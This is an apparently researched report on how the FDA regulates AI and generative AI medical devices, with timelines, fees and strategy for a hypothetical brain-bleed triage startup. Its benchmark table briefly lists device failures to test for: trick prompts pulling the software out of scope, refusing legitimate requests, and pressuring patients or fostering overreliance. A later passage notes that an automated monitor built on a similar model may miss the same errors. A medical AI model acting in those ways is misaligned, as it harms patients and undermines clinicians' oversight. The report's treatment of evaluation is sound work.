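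The records of that clearance largely explain the conflict. The FDA cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes, and its predicate, d-Nav, also calculates insulin doses. A clinician sets the treatment plan, including the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose target and rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses by typing, chatting or speaking. The software calculates the next dose from the plan, and by default it cannot change a dose by more than 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

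Neither UpDoc nor the FDA mentions a language model in its public summary. For the submission, UpDoc tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but ran no clinical tests. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc's change control plan requires every update to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the same inputs must always produce the same dose.

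The health department's statement and UpDoc's are therefore compatible if the department counts a device as generative only when the generative model itself performs the medical function. That is the most likely explanation, but the records do not confirm it or identify which model, if any, was in the version the FDA reviewed. The consultancy Innolitics was unsure in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) whether the June announcement concerned this clearance or a newer one. It noted 2024 reports that UpDoc used several language models, including GPT-4.

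A fixed dosing rule will still calculate the wrong dose if the software records the wrong number, such as 150 when the patient says "115." Innolitics argues that the main danger in a product like this is that the model will extract the wrong facts, since it can't invent a dose. The 20% limit reduces the harm that one such error can do.

A company can also use a foundation model in a product with a fixed output. IntuitionLabs, a life sciences advisory firm, lists a 2026 clearance for Aidoc triage software that uses one. The brain-bleed startup could likewise replace its own neural network with a foundation model. If the product still only sent alerts, the planned test on 108 scans with a bleed would work as before, but the startup would find it harder to show that the model had not been trained on those scans.

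Products that generate findings are at an earlier stage. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners each hold a Breakthrough designation for software that interprets chest X-rays and drafts reports, and Modella AI holds one for a tool that analyzes pathology images and clinical data. The Congressional Research Service reports that RecovryAI's patient-facing application received the designation in March 2026.

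Until the FDA says what it wants, many other companies are sticking to administrative tools and other software that isn't regulated as a medical device. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's scheme for foundation-model files is part of a broader discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency's device center published on August 18, 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. On its page for the paper, the FDA says it is not proposing policy changes or telling companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

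Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives a detailed account of the contents. The FDA would judge the risk of each generative function on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, which has four levels:

- It gives information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for heart disease risk.
- It gives information that directs an action, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care.
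- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would rank below starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

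A company could not lower its product's ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that tells the patient what to do. Software for patients might rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to check it. The FDA would also look at whole, realistic conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but says the FDA has not given companies or reviewers a consistent way to place a product on them. It worries that a small change in how a company describes its product could lead to much heavier requirements, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries. It also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. An app that suggests a topic for the next appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change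 a dose today.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies some larger gaps. The FDA has not said which generative functions count as devices, how the axes relate to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The startup could probably place its report assistant near the middle of the grid and still not know what study to run.

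### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

The FDA proposes to evaluate generative AI somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors. No licensing exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a range of skills, and other doctors then supervise the new doctor's work. A software company would begin with benchmarks, standard tests it can run in large numbers without involving patients. It would test the finished product as hospitals or patients will use it, because a foundation model's scores do not show how a product built on it behaves.

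| Group | Element | What the company would check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Whether the software notices danger as a conversation develops, without sending everyone to the hospital |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether trick prompts, emotional pressure or long chats draw it into other tasks, and whether it refuses legitimate requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Whether it avoids false confidence and defers to a clinician when it should |
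| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and accuracy | Whether it follows current guidelines and knows about drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions before settling on an explanation |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Whether it gets doses and unit conversions right and questions implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether patients understand it, and whether it pressures them or encourages overreliance |
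| Generalizability | Robustness | Whether its answers hold up when testers repeat or reword a question |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Whether it works equally well across patient groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and use of tools | Whether it notices when a tool fails and waits for human approval before a step it cannot undo |

Each company would use the elements that fit its product's intended use and risk. For instance, the startup's report assistant would need strong results on accuracy and robustness but might skip the planning test if it cannot take actions itself.

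Benchmark tests can miss problems that appear only in a working hospital, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm benchmark results, in increasing order of rigor and patient exposure.

| Approach | What the startup might do with its report assistant |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run it on stored scans and compare its drafts with the original reports |
| Shadow deployment | Run it on new scans in a hospital but hide the drafts from staff |
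| Standardized interactions | Have people act out scripted encounters with it (trained actors would play patients if the software were for patients) |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its output on real cases, with or without knowing who wrote it |
| Prospective study | Let radiologists use it on new patients and measure the results, perhaps in a randomized trial |

The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case. Where no single answer is correct, it suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a median clinician. Software that matches the median clinician may still fall well short of a panel, so the choice could decide whether a product passes. The FDA also appears willing to let a language model grade the answers, if that model is independent of both the device company and the developer of the device's model. This could spare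 a startup thousands of expert readings, but it would first have to show that the grading model agrees with experts.

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. The harder problem, Lenz writes, is the earlier step of writing the design requirements from which companies derive their passing scores. The FDA doesn't discuss how to write them for software whose output varies. A startup could specify "sends the alert within three minutes", but it is much harder to specify what counts as a good enough report.

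The Chamber dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, humanlike ability. It would rather have companies test the specific tasks a product is meant to perform. The FDA already intends to choose benchmarks according to intended use, so the practical difference may be small. A general exam would let reviewers compare scores across products, though, if every company used the same one.

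### When another company supplies the model

Few startups can afford to train a large language model, so most will build on one from a bigger company. They may know little about the model's training data or weaknesses, but they have to prove that the finished device works.

The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, and device companies could refer to it in their submissions with the developer's permission. The file could describe the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in health care, results for different patient groups, and guardrails. It could also include a promise to notify device companies before updates. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the file to those the FDA keeps for drug ingredients, which let the maker of a gel capsule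 show its recipe to the agency without revealing it to the drug company that buys the capsules.

The file would be voluntary, which is its weak point. The FDA refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. A large AI company earns little from medical startups compared with its other customers, and might not want to answer a regulator's questions for their sake. It might file if several device makers asked or a competitor had already done so. A startup doesn't have to wait for a new policy, because the FDA already has a master file program for devices. Innolitics reports that in a 2024 pre-submission, FDA staff suggested using it for a third-party model.

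Updates are a more immediate problem because the supplier may change the model, and therefore the startup's device, without the startup knowing. The FDA asks how companies should detect and respond to such changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls. A startup could negotiate for a fixed version with advance notice of its retirement, and rerun a standard set of test questions every night to catch unannounced changes. It could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, which would give it full control over updates but make it responsible for the model's security.

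### Comments and next steps

The FDA took comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500 (RAPS, *GenAI*). They came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A startup that builds on someone else's model could then be held responsible for failures it has limited means to investigate.

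In early November the FDA was still planning a policy. Covington's lawyers think formal guidance could take months or years. They point out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. Meanwhile the agency made policy through individual decisions, authorizing the first change control plans as early as 2020. The first authorization of a generative device may likewise show other companies what the FDA will accept, well before it issues guidance.

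### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after sale. The company might periodically rerun its benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

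Innolitics makes a strong case for exchanging some proof before sale for monitoring afterward. A study before sale covers one version of the software and one group of patients, months before launch, and the startup has to pay for it before it has any revenue. Some startups run out of money at this stage. Monitoring covers the current version and the patients who use it, and it can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Startups could also pay for it out of sales. Innolitics has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells engineering and regulatory services to these companies, but its point about open-ended software is sound. If testers can't cover the range of possible conversations in advance, a larger study before sale will still leave much of the risk unknown.

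Allowing earlier sale in exchange for monitoring works only if the monitoring finds dangerous errors quickly, which depends heavily on how many outputs someone checks. Suppose a chatbot for patients gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 2,000 conversations. A test of 500 conversations before sale has only about a 22% chance of including one, and a test of 3,000 has about a 78% chance. If the chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month after launch, about five patients a month get a dangerous answer. Clinicians who review a random 2% of conversations would take an average of ten months to find one, and by then about 50 patients would have received a dangerous answer. If an automated checker sent 80% of dangerous answers to a clinician, the company would usually find the problem by the first or second one. But a checker built on a similar model might make the same mistakes as the chatbot and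 miss them.

Someone also has to act on what the monitoring finds. A company has little reason to look hard for evidence that might force it to withdraw its main product. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that vendors don't always make sure their products keep working. The FDA could reduce this problem by agreeing with each company, before sale, on a limit past which the company must switch the product off, and by having outsiders check whether the product has passed it.

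Hospitals may have to supply the staff and data for monitoring. In response to an earlier FDA request about AI devices in general, the American Hospital Association wanted monitoring to focus on higher-risk products and warned that rural and safety-net hospitals lack resources, 24x7 reported. The device industry group AdvaMed, commenting on the same subject, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring, according to MedTech Dive. If companies got earlier entry and then got the monitoring rules weakened, patients would bear the extra risk without the protection meant to justify it.

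Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal authority to enforce the ideas about monitoring. The agency has said in guidance on De Novo requests and premarket approvals that data collected after sale can sometimes resolve remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

Market entry before full proof makes most sense for a product whose errors do limited harm, are easy to notice and can be stopped by switching the software off. Software that drafts radiology reports comes close to meeting these conditions, if radiologists read the scan themselves and correct the draft. Software that tells patients at home whether their chest pain is serious does not, because a patient who is wrongly reassured may die before anyone reviews the conversation.

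### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of this exchange in its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, which lets selected companies offer digital health devices before authorization while they collect data on patients. The pilot goes further than the discussion paper because a company can enter the market with no premarket review of effectiveness.

The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires participating companies to be based in the United States. Their devices must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment for one of a short list of conditions, which includes high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety. The devices must not pose a potential for serious risk to patients. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. The brain-bleed startup could not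 take part, because its product is for hospital emergencies.

The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that makes recurring payments for managing a patient's chronic condition and rewards better results. The FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements, such as premarket authorization, only when a company offers its device to or through organizations in ACCESS. A company that sold the same device elsewhere for the same use would still need authorization. For a startup, the link to ACCESS matters as much as the FDA's leniency because the company can earn money while collecting evidence.

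Before selecting a company for the pilot, the FDA may ask for evidence that the company's device is adequately safe and could plausibly help patients, and for a plan to limit risks. It may also ask for performance goals, a statistical analysis plan, and interim reports, for example every six months. It expects every participant to eventually apply for authorization using data from the pilot.

| Participant | Product |
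|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose monitoring with "AI insights" for people with or at risk of diabetes, and an aid in screening for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | A tool for managing high blood pressure |
| SonderMind | A smartphone app for adults with anxiety or depression, for use alongside therapy or medication |
| Limbic | Cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone from an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician |

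Dexcom was the first participant selected for the FDA's TEMPO pilot, on July 22, 2026, according to the agency's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). Limbic and SonderMind later brought the total to four, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA stresses that it has not evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. Limbic is based in London, but a foreign company can presumably qualify through a US entity, since the FDA asks only for a domestic entity with a federal tax number and device records at a registered US facility.

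Limbic's service is the clearest test of generative AI in the pilot. The FDA might accept some uncertainty about it because many people already use general chatbots for mental health support. At an FDA advisory meeting, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had done so. A service with clinician oversight and a duty to report harms may be safer than what those people would otherwise use, but the pilot will not show this unless someone compares the two.

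The pilot should show whether small companies can collect usable data during ordinary care, and how often they report problems. It will provide weaker evidence that the devices improve health. People often seek treatment for depression when they feel worst, and many would improve without it. The FDA asks for performance goals but does not say that companies need a comparison group, so a company could meet its goal partly because its patients would have recovered anyway. Rare harms will also be hard to detect. If a device seriously harmed 1 in 2,000 patients and 1,000 patients used it, the chance of seeing no such harm would be about 61%.

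Companies can ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review boards, and the agency will decide case by case. If it agrees, some patients may help test an unproven device without the formal explanation they would get in a clinical trial.

The FDA will face its hardest decision if a participant's results are poor, because enforcing the terms would mean stopping a service that patients already rely on and Medicare already pays for.

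## Timelines, fees and the cost of delay

Unlike the companies in the TEMPO pilot, the brain-bleed startup cannot sell its software while it collects evidence. It has to pay its staff until the FDA clears the product and a hospital buys it, which costs far more than the FDA's fee.

### The review clock, elapsed time and development time

The FDA collects fees from device companies under the Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA). In return, it agrees to review goals, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Most goals count only FDA days, the calendar days an accepted submission spends under review at the agency.

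Total time to decision also includes the days a company spends answering the FDA's questions. FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, a draft of the next agreement, defines it for a 510(k) as the calendar days from receipt of an accepted submission to the decision. A startup's total development time is longer because it runs from the first data agreement to the first sale.

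| Submission | FDA goal for fiscal 2027 | Average total time | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Decide 95% within 90 FDA days | 141 days | Filed in fiscal 2025, decided by June 30, 2026 |
| De Novo | Decide 90% within 150 FDA days | 278 days | Filed in fiscal 2025, decided by June 30, 2026 |
| PMA | Decide 90% within 180 FDA days, or 320 with an advisory committee | About 599 days | Approved in the first half of 2026 |
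| Pre-Submission | Send written feedback on 90% within 70 days, or five days before the meeting if that is sooner | 62 days | Filed in fiscal 2025 |

The PMA average comes from an analysis by the investment bank BTIG that MedTech Dive reported. It covers only 23 approvals, and a few very slow reviews raised it from about 402 days the year before. The other averages come from FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The De Novo average will probably rise, because 12 of the 62 accepted requests from fiscal 2025 were still waiting for a decision.

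If the FDA misses a review-time goal, the company does not get its authorization automatically. If the agency has not decided on a 510(k) within 100 FDA days, it must tell the company in writing what is holding up the decision.

### How a request for information stops the clock

Under the FDA's guidance on the 510(k) review clock (2022), the agency first has 15 days to check that a submission is complete. If something is missing, the clock does not start until the company supplies it. Reviewers then aim to contact the company by day 60, either to say that they will settle the remaining points by email as the review continues or to formally request additional information.

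A formal request puts the submission on hold and stops the clock. The company has 180 calendar days to answer every point, and the clock resumes when the FDA receives a complete response. If the brain-bleed startup gets a request on day 60 and takes 100 days to answer, the FDA can decide on day 190 and still meet its 90-day goal.

A partial answer does not extend the 180-day limit on a hold. If the startup replies on day 170 and leaves one question open, the FDA puts the submission back on hold as of the original date, leaving at most ten days to finish. After 180 days the FDA treats the submission as withdrawn, and the startup has to file a new one. NIH's *Additional Information Requests* (2024) gives the same deadline for De Novo requests.

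FDA Law Blog's *Mastering Responses to FDA 510(k) AI Letters* warns that the 180 days allowed for a response can pass quickly if the company needs new tests or wants the FDA's opinion on its planned response. For example, if reviewers ask for more scans from one maker's machines, a startup that has to find another hospital, negotiate a contract and hire three neuroradiologists could easily miss the deadline. It can protect itself by keeping some unused test scans in reserve and its experts under contract until the FDA decides.

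### Actual review times

By the end of June 2026, the FDA's radiology office, which would review the startup's product, had decided 461 of the 510(k)s filed in fiscal 2025. It decided all of them within 90 FDA days, which exclude time an application is on hold while the company answers questions. Companies waited 150 days on average, including 72 days on hold. A fifth had a decision within 86 days, and a fifth waited 231 days or more. About four in five spent at least eight days on hold, so the startup will probably get a request for more information.

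Refusals are rare in radiology, but some submissions never get a decision. Of the 455 radiology 510(k)s that the FDA accepted in fiscal 2024, it cleared 411 and refused 11. Companies withdrew another 24, and nine lapsed because the companies did not answer in time. The average times exclude these 33. De Novo requests fail much more often. In the same year, the FDA granted 29 of the 72 it accepted across all specialties.

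The newest figures are the most misleading because the quickest reviews finish first. The fiscal 2026 510(k)s that the FDA had decided by June took an average of 87 days, but they were fewer than half of those it had accepted.

AI devices take about as long to clear as radiology devices. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counted 295 AI device clearances in 2025, which took an average of 150 days and a median of 142. About a quarter took less than 90 days, and 22% took more than 200. In the second quarter of 2026, the median for an ordinary ("Traditional") 510(k) was 170.5 days, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. The two De Novo grants in that quarter took 328 and 485 days.

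AI devices may take longer to review than similar conventional ones. BCG, a consultancy, found a median of 133 days for AI devices and 106 for conventional ones. Device executives and FDA sources attributed the difference partly to a shortage of staff who could review software. BCG also found that using outside reviewers accredited by the FDA cut the median from 114 days to 29 for conventional devices, but only from 134 to 115 for AI devices.

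### Fees and who pays less

The fees for fiscal 2027, which runs from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027, appear in FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

| Fee | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval application | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| Annual registration | $13,785 | $13,785 |

Submission fees rose 10% from the year before, and the registration fee rose 21%. The FDA may waive the registration fee for a small business that shows financial hardship, but not for its first registration. A company pays the submission fee before the review begins, whether or not the FDA authorizes the product.

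Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a small business is one with no more than $100 million in gross receipts or sales in its latest tax year, including those of its affiliates. Most startups qualify, though one controlled by a large company may not. A company has to apply to the FDA for small-business status. One with no more than $30 million in receipts or sales can also have the fee waived on its first PMA. In fiscal 2025, small businesses were 51% of the companies filing 510(k)s and 81% of those filing De Novo requests, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

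### The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032

The current fee agreement expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA and the industry have drafted its successor, which the agency plans to send to Congress in January 2027. An FDA official said in November that the midterm election results were unlikely to affect the agreement's renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

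| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission fees | Up 10% in fiscal 2027 | Lower for every type in fiscal 2028 |
| Small-business discount | Open to US and foreign companies | US companies only |
| Registration fee | Same for everyone; small businesses can seek a hardship waiver | Lower for US sites and higher for foreign ones; small US companies can get a waiver without showing hardship |
| Pre-Submission | Free | $2,000 for some first requests, credited toward the later submission fee |
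| Narrow follow-up question | Same timetable as any Pre-Submission | Written answer within 45 days |

At 2027 rates, the standard fee would cost a foreign startup only $21,490 more than the small business fee for a 510(k), but $143,265 more for a De Novo request and nearly $478,000 more for a PMA. Some foreign founders may respond by setting up a US company, but to get the discount, the company would need a US tax return and the FDA would have to accept it as a US small business.

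The FDA does not promise much faster reviews. The draft agreement sets a goal of 128 days for the average 510(k) in fiscal 2028, falling to 112 by 2032. But the current agreement already set a goal of 112 days for fiscal 2025, when the actual average was 141. The official calculation excludes the fastest and slowest 2% of cases, but that is unlikely to close a gap that large.

De Novo applicants might gain more. They would meet with reviewers in the first 30 days, and the FDA intends to consider giving them longer to answer questions, perhaps 360 days. A startup with enough cash could use the extra time to run a new study without restarting its application.

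### What a day of delay costs

If a startup spends $300,000 a month, or about $10,000 a day, its small-business fee for a 510(k) equals about 17 hours of spending. If it takes the full 180 days to answer a request for information, it spends about $1.8 million while it does so, or 250 times the fee.

| Route | Small-business fee | Spending during an average review |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $7,163 | $1.4 million |
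| De Novo | $47,755 | $2.8 million |
| PMA | $159,183 | $6.0 million |

These figures overstate the cost if the staff have other useful work, such as building a second product. The startup could also cut spending during a hold, though it would risk losing the engineers it needs to answer the FDA's questions. But the figures leave out lost sales and the chance that a competitor signs up the hospitals first.

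Even a rough estimate of the cost of delay helps a startup decide how much to spend on evidence. In a hypothetical case, a startup spends $10,000 a day, and $150,000 of extra scans and expert readings would cut its chance of a 180-day hold from 40% to 20%. That would save it an average of $360,000 in spending. A founder who spends less on the accuracy study to save cash may therefore run out of money sooner.

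### Pre-Submissions and narrow claims

Companies ask the FDA questions before they file because a hold costs so much. The agency received 4,431 Pre-Submissions in fiscal 2025, more than the 3,966 510(k)s filed directly with it. Feedback takes about two months, but a startup can ask while it is still labeling training scans, so the wait need not delay its work.

The startup should ask the FDA questions whose answers could change its study, such as whether the agency will accept CuraRad-ICH as the predicate and whether it agrees with the 80% minimum for sensitivity and specificity, the smallest bleed that counts, and the mix of scanners and hospitals. If reviewers object to the mix before the startup buys its test scans, it can change a contract, but if they object on day 60 of the review, it has to buy more scans during the hold.

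A startup still needs clearance after receiving favorable feedback. Under the draft agreement, the FDA intends to stand by its advice if the later submission matches what the company described, but new safety questions can change that advice. Reviewers are also unlikely to check the startup's results in advance.

A company can also reduce the risk of a hold by making fewer claims. The FDA puts the whole submission on hold even if its questions concern only one claim. If the startup includes children and reviewers find too few pediatric scans, its adult product is delayed too. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) describes a study in which the median review took 162 days for AI devices labeled for children and 134 days for others. The 28-day difference, worth about $280,000 to the startup, may partly reflect the kinds of device that include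 children. Still, it gives a company with limited money a reason to leave children out, which may leave pediatric hospitals with no product to buy.

A startup can add claims after its first clearance. For some changes to its own device, it can file a "Special" 510(k), a shorter type of submission. The FDA cleared 12 of these for AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, in a median of 29 days, and Innolitics reports that some of them changed the patient population. But if the FDA decides that a change needs a Traditional 510(k), it puts the submission on hold until the company files the correct type. A startup counting on a 29-day review should first check that its change qualifies.

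### Raising money against milestones

Startups often raise money in stages, each after an event that makes the company less risky. The founders can then usually raise the same amount by selling a smaller share of the company. For the brain-bleed startup, the events that reduce risk might be a signed data agreement, FDA feedback on the test plan, a successful accuracy study and clearance.

There is little public evidence about how review times affect fundraising. Ryan Zimmerman, an analyst at BTIG, wrote that the timing of authorization matters more than the number of authorizations, particularly for smaller companies, because it affects how long their capital lasts. Data on review times support his judgment. A startup that raises only enough to last through an average review of 150 days has roughly a 40% chance of running short, since 40% of radiology 510(k)s took 166 days or more.

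Planning for 270 days instead of 150 would be safer. That allows for an FDA request for more information on day 60, a full 180-day hold and the FDA's remaining 30 days of review. The slowest radiology decision from fiscal 2025 took 275 days. The extra 120 days would cost about $1.2 million. Without that money, the startup might have to raise funds during a hold, when investors can see that the FDA has unanswered questions.

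### A dated plan for the brain-bleed startup

Suppose the startup signs its first data agreement in January 2027. Its plan might look like this:

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 4, 2027 | Sign the first data agreement and start collecting training scans | Assumed |
| May 3 | Send the FDA a Pre-Submission with the test plan | Assumed |
| July 4 | Receive written feedback after 62 days | Sourced: FDA average |
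| September 1 | Freeze the model, with test scans ready from three other hospitals | Assumed |
| November 30 | Finish the accuracy study on 274 scans, with 822 expert readings | Number of scans calculated; three months assumed |
| February 1, 2028 | File the 510(k) | Assumed |
| February 16 | Pass the FDA's completeness check | Sourced: 15-day limit |
| April 1 | Receive a request for more information | Sourced: 60-day goal |
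| June 30 | Receive clearance, 150 days after filing | Sourced: radiology average |
| September 30 | Make the first sale | Assumed: three months for the contract, security checks and installation |

The plan takes 635 days, or about 21 months, and costs about $6.3 million at a constant $300,000 a month, though the startup would probably spend less at first and more later. If the review takes 231 days, as in the slowest fifth of radiology reviews, clearance moves to September 19 and the first sale to mid-December, adding $810,000 in costs.

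The FDA's review takes about 78 of the 635 days, or an eighth. If the agency worked twice as fast, the startup would reach its first sale less than six weeks sooner. The FDA's requirements cause more than an eighth of the wait, though, because the startup also spends months on an accuracy study and records that the agency requires. The startup would need to do some of that work anyway to convince a hospital to buy.

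The assumed dates are the least reliable part of the plan. Hospital lawyers could take six months to sign a data agreement. The software could also fail its accuracy study by chance, and a new test set could take another four months and cost $1.2 million.

The startup would file in fiscal 2028, and the FDA has not yet set the fee for that year. It can budget the 2027 fee of $7,163, because even a large difference between the two would not matter much. Its Pre-Submission would be free, since it would come before the proposed $2,000 charge.

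### Published estimates of development cost

Founders and lobbyists often quote sums much larger than $6.3 million. The best-known come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), a survey of more than 200 device companies by Makower, Meer and Denend. On average, the companies put the cost of taking a 510(k) product from concept to clearance at about $31 million, including $24 million for activities that depended on or related to the FDA. The figures for a PMA product were $94 million and $75 million.

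The survey predates the FDA's device type for triage software. It covers medical devices in general, many of which need factories, laboratory testing or clinical trials that software that analyzes stored scans does not. Trade groups for device makers and venture capital investors supported the study, and both had an interest in showing that regulation was expensive. Companies also estimated their own costs, and a careful company would do much of the work they counted as FDA-related, such as testing whether the product works, even without a regulator.

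An estimate funded by the Department of Health and Human Services is no better suited to a startup building AI software, because it covers complex devices that treat patients, such as implants. *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (2022), by Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, puts the average cost at $54 million, or $522 million after adding the cost of failed projects and of tying up investors' money for years. Anyone who quotes either figure should say what it includes.

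The $6.3 million estimate for the startup leaves out failed projects, investors' returns, research before the first data agreement and most sales costs. Most of it is an assumed payroll multiplied by time. A founder can make a better estimate by replacing the $300,000 with the company's own monthly spending and the assumed dates with those in its signed contracts.

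## Choosing a first product and a way to be paid

The brain-bleed startup's plan ends with clearance in June 2028 and a first sale three months later. Clearance lets the company sell its software, but it doesn't require hospitals to buy it or insurers to pay for it. The FDA doesn't consider price. Morgan Lewis, in *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion*, writes that wearables, telehealth software and coaching apps have "often struggled with reimbursement, even after obtaining FDA authorization". The founders therefore need to decide what to build and who will pay for it at the same time.

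### Four first products

| Plan | Evidence before the first sale | Claims allowed | Time to first revenue | Exposure to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow tool that the FDA doesn't regulate | Whatever convinces a hospital | No claim to find or triage disease on scans | Perhaps 9 months (assumed) | High, because competitors need no authorization either |
| Narrow 510(k) product, widened later | Accuracy study on 274 scans | Alerts radiologists to suspected bleeds | About 21 months | High, but each competitor must run its own study |
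| De Novo product that opens a category | Its own proof that benefits outweigh risks | A use that no other company can yet claim | About 25 months or more | Low at first, then high |
| Software supplied through a device maker or marketplace | The same, though a device maker may run the submission | Whatever the authorization covers | Similar to a 510(k), with a quicker sale | The partner can replace the software |

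The 21 months come from the startup's dated plan. The De Novo figure uses the 278-day average instead of the 150-day review and optimistically assumes that the same study would be enough.

A workflow tool, such as the program that reads finished radiology reports, brings in money about a year earlier. It also gives the startup signed contracts and a connection to hospital systems, which it will need later. But the startup has to keep the tool outside the legal definition of a device, and a company that already sells reporting software to the hospital could add the same feature.

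With a narrow 510(k), the startup can sell the product it set out to build and add others one at a time, as Aidoc has done with its triage software. The drawback is competition from the many companies that already have triage clearances. In *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026) linked FDA clearances to patents, publications and company accounts in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Firms that brought AI devices to market had higher labor productivity, but the effect on profit margins was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. They suggest that new competitors are pushing prices down, which fits the crowded triage market, but they inferred this from margins and did not measure prices.

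A De Novo product avoids this for a while. Viz.ai had a head start of about 26 months over CuraCloud, whose triage product flags a different condition, and could use that time to sign up hospitals.

Selling through a partner mainly helps with sales. A hospital that already uses a marketplace has finished most of the contract and security work, so the startup might save some of the three months it had allowed for its first sale, but little of the 18 months before that. Shermatov and colleagues found that firms with outside AI research partners were more likely to bring out an AI device, that the effect was larger for small firms, and that industry and clinical partners helped more than academic ones. Firms that attract good partners may also be better firms, and the statistical model can only partly correct for that.

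In a partnership between a startup and an equipment manufacturer, the manufacturer has the stronger bargaining position. A few big manufacturers dominate AI imaging equipment, so a startup that wants its software inside a scanner has few companies to approach. If the software becomes part of the device, the manufacturer also decides when to release updates. Some partners eventually buy the product. Lee, Jay and colleagues (2026) found in *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* that public companies had acquired 14 of their 26 devices, while private companies had developed nearly all of their 44 in-house.

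The narrow 510(k) is the best of the four options for the brain-bleed startup. The startup's main asset is a model that reads CT scans, which rules out the workflow tool, and its product already has a predicate, which rules out a De Novo request.

### Hospital subscriptions

Most triage software is sold by subscription. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, generally pays a hospital a single sum for each inpatient case, based on diagnosis, treatment and severity of illness, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) in *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). The hospital normally gets the same sum whether or not software flagged the scan, so it pays for the subscription out of its own budget.

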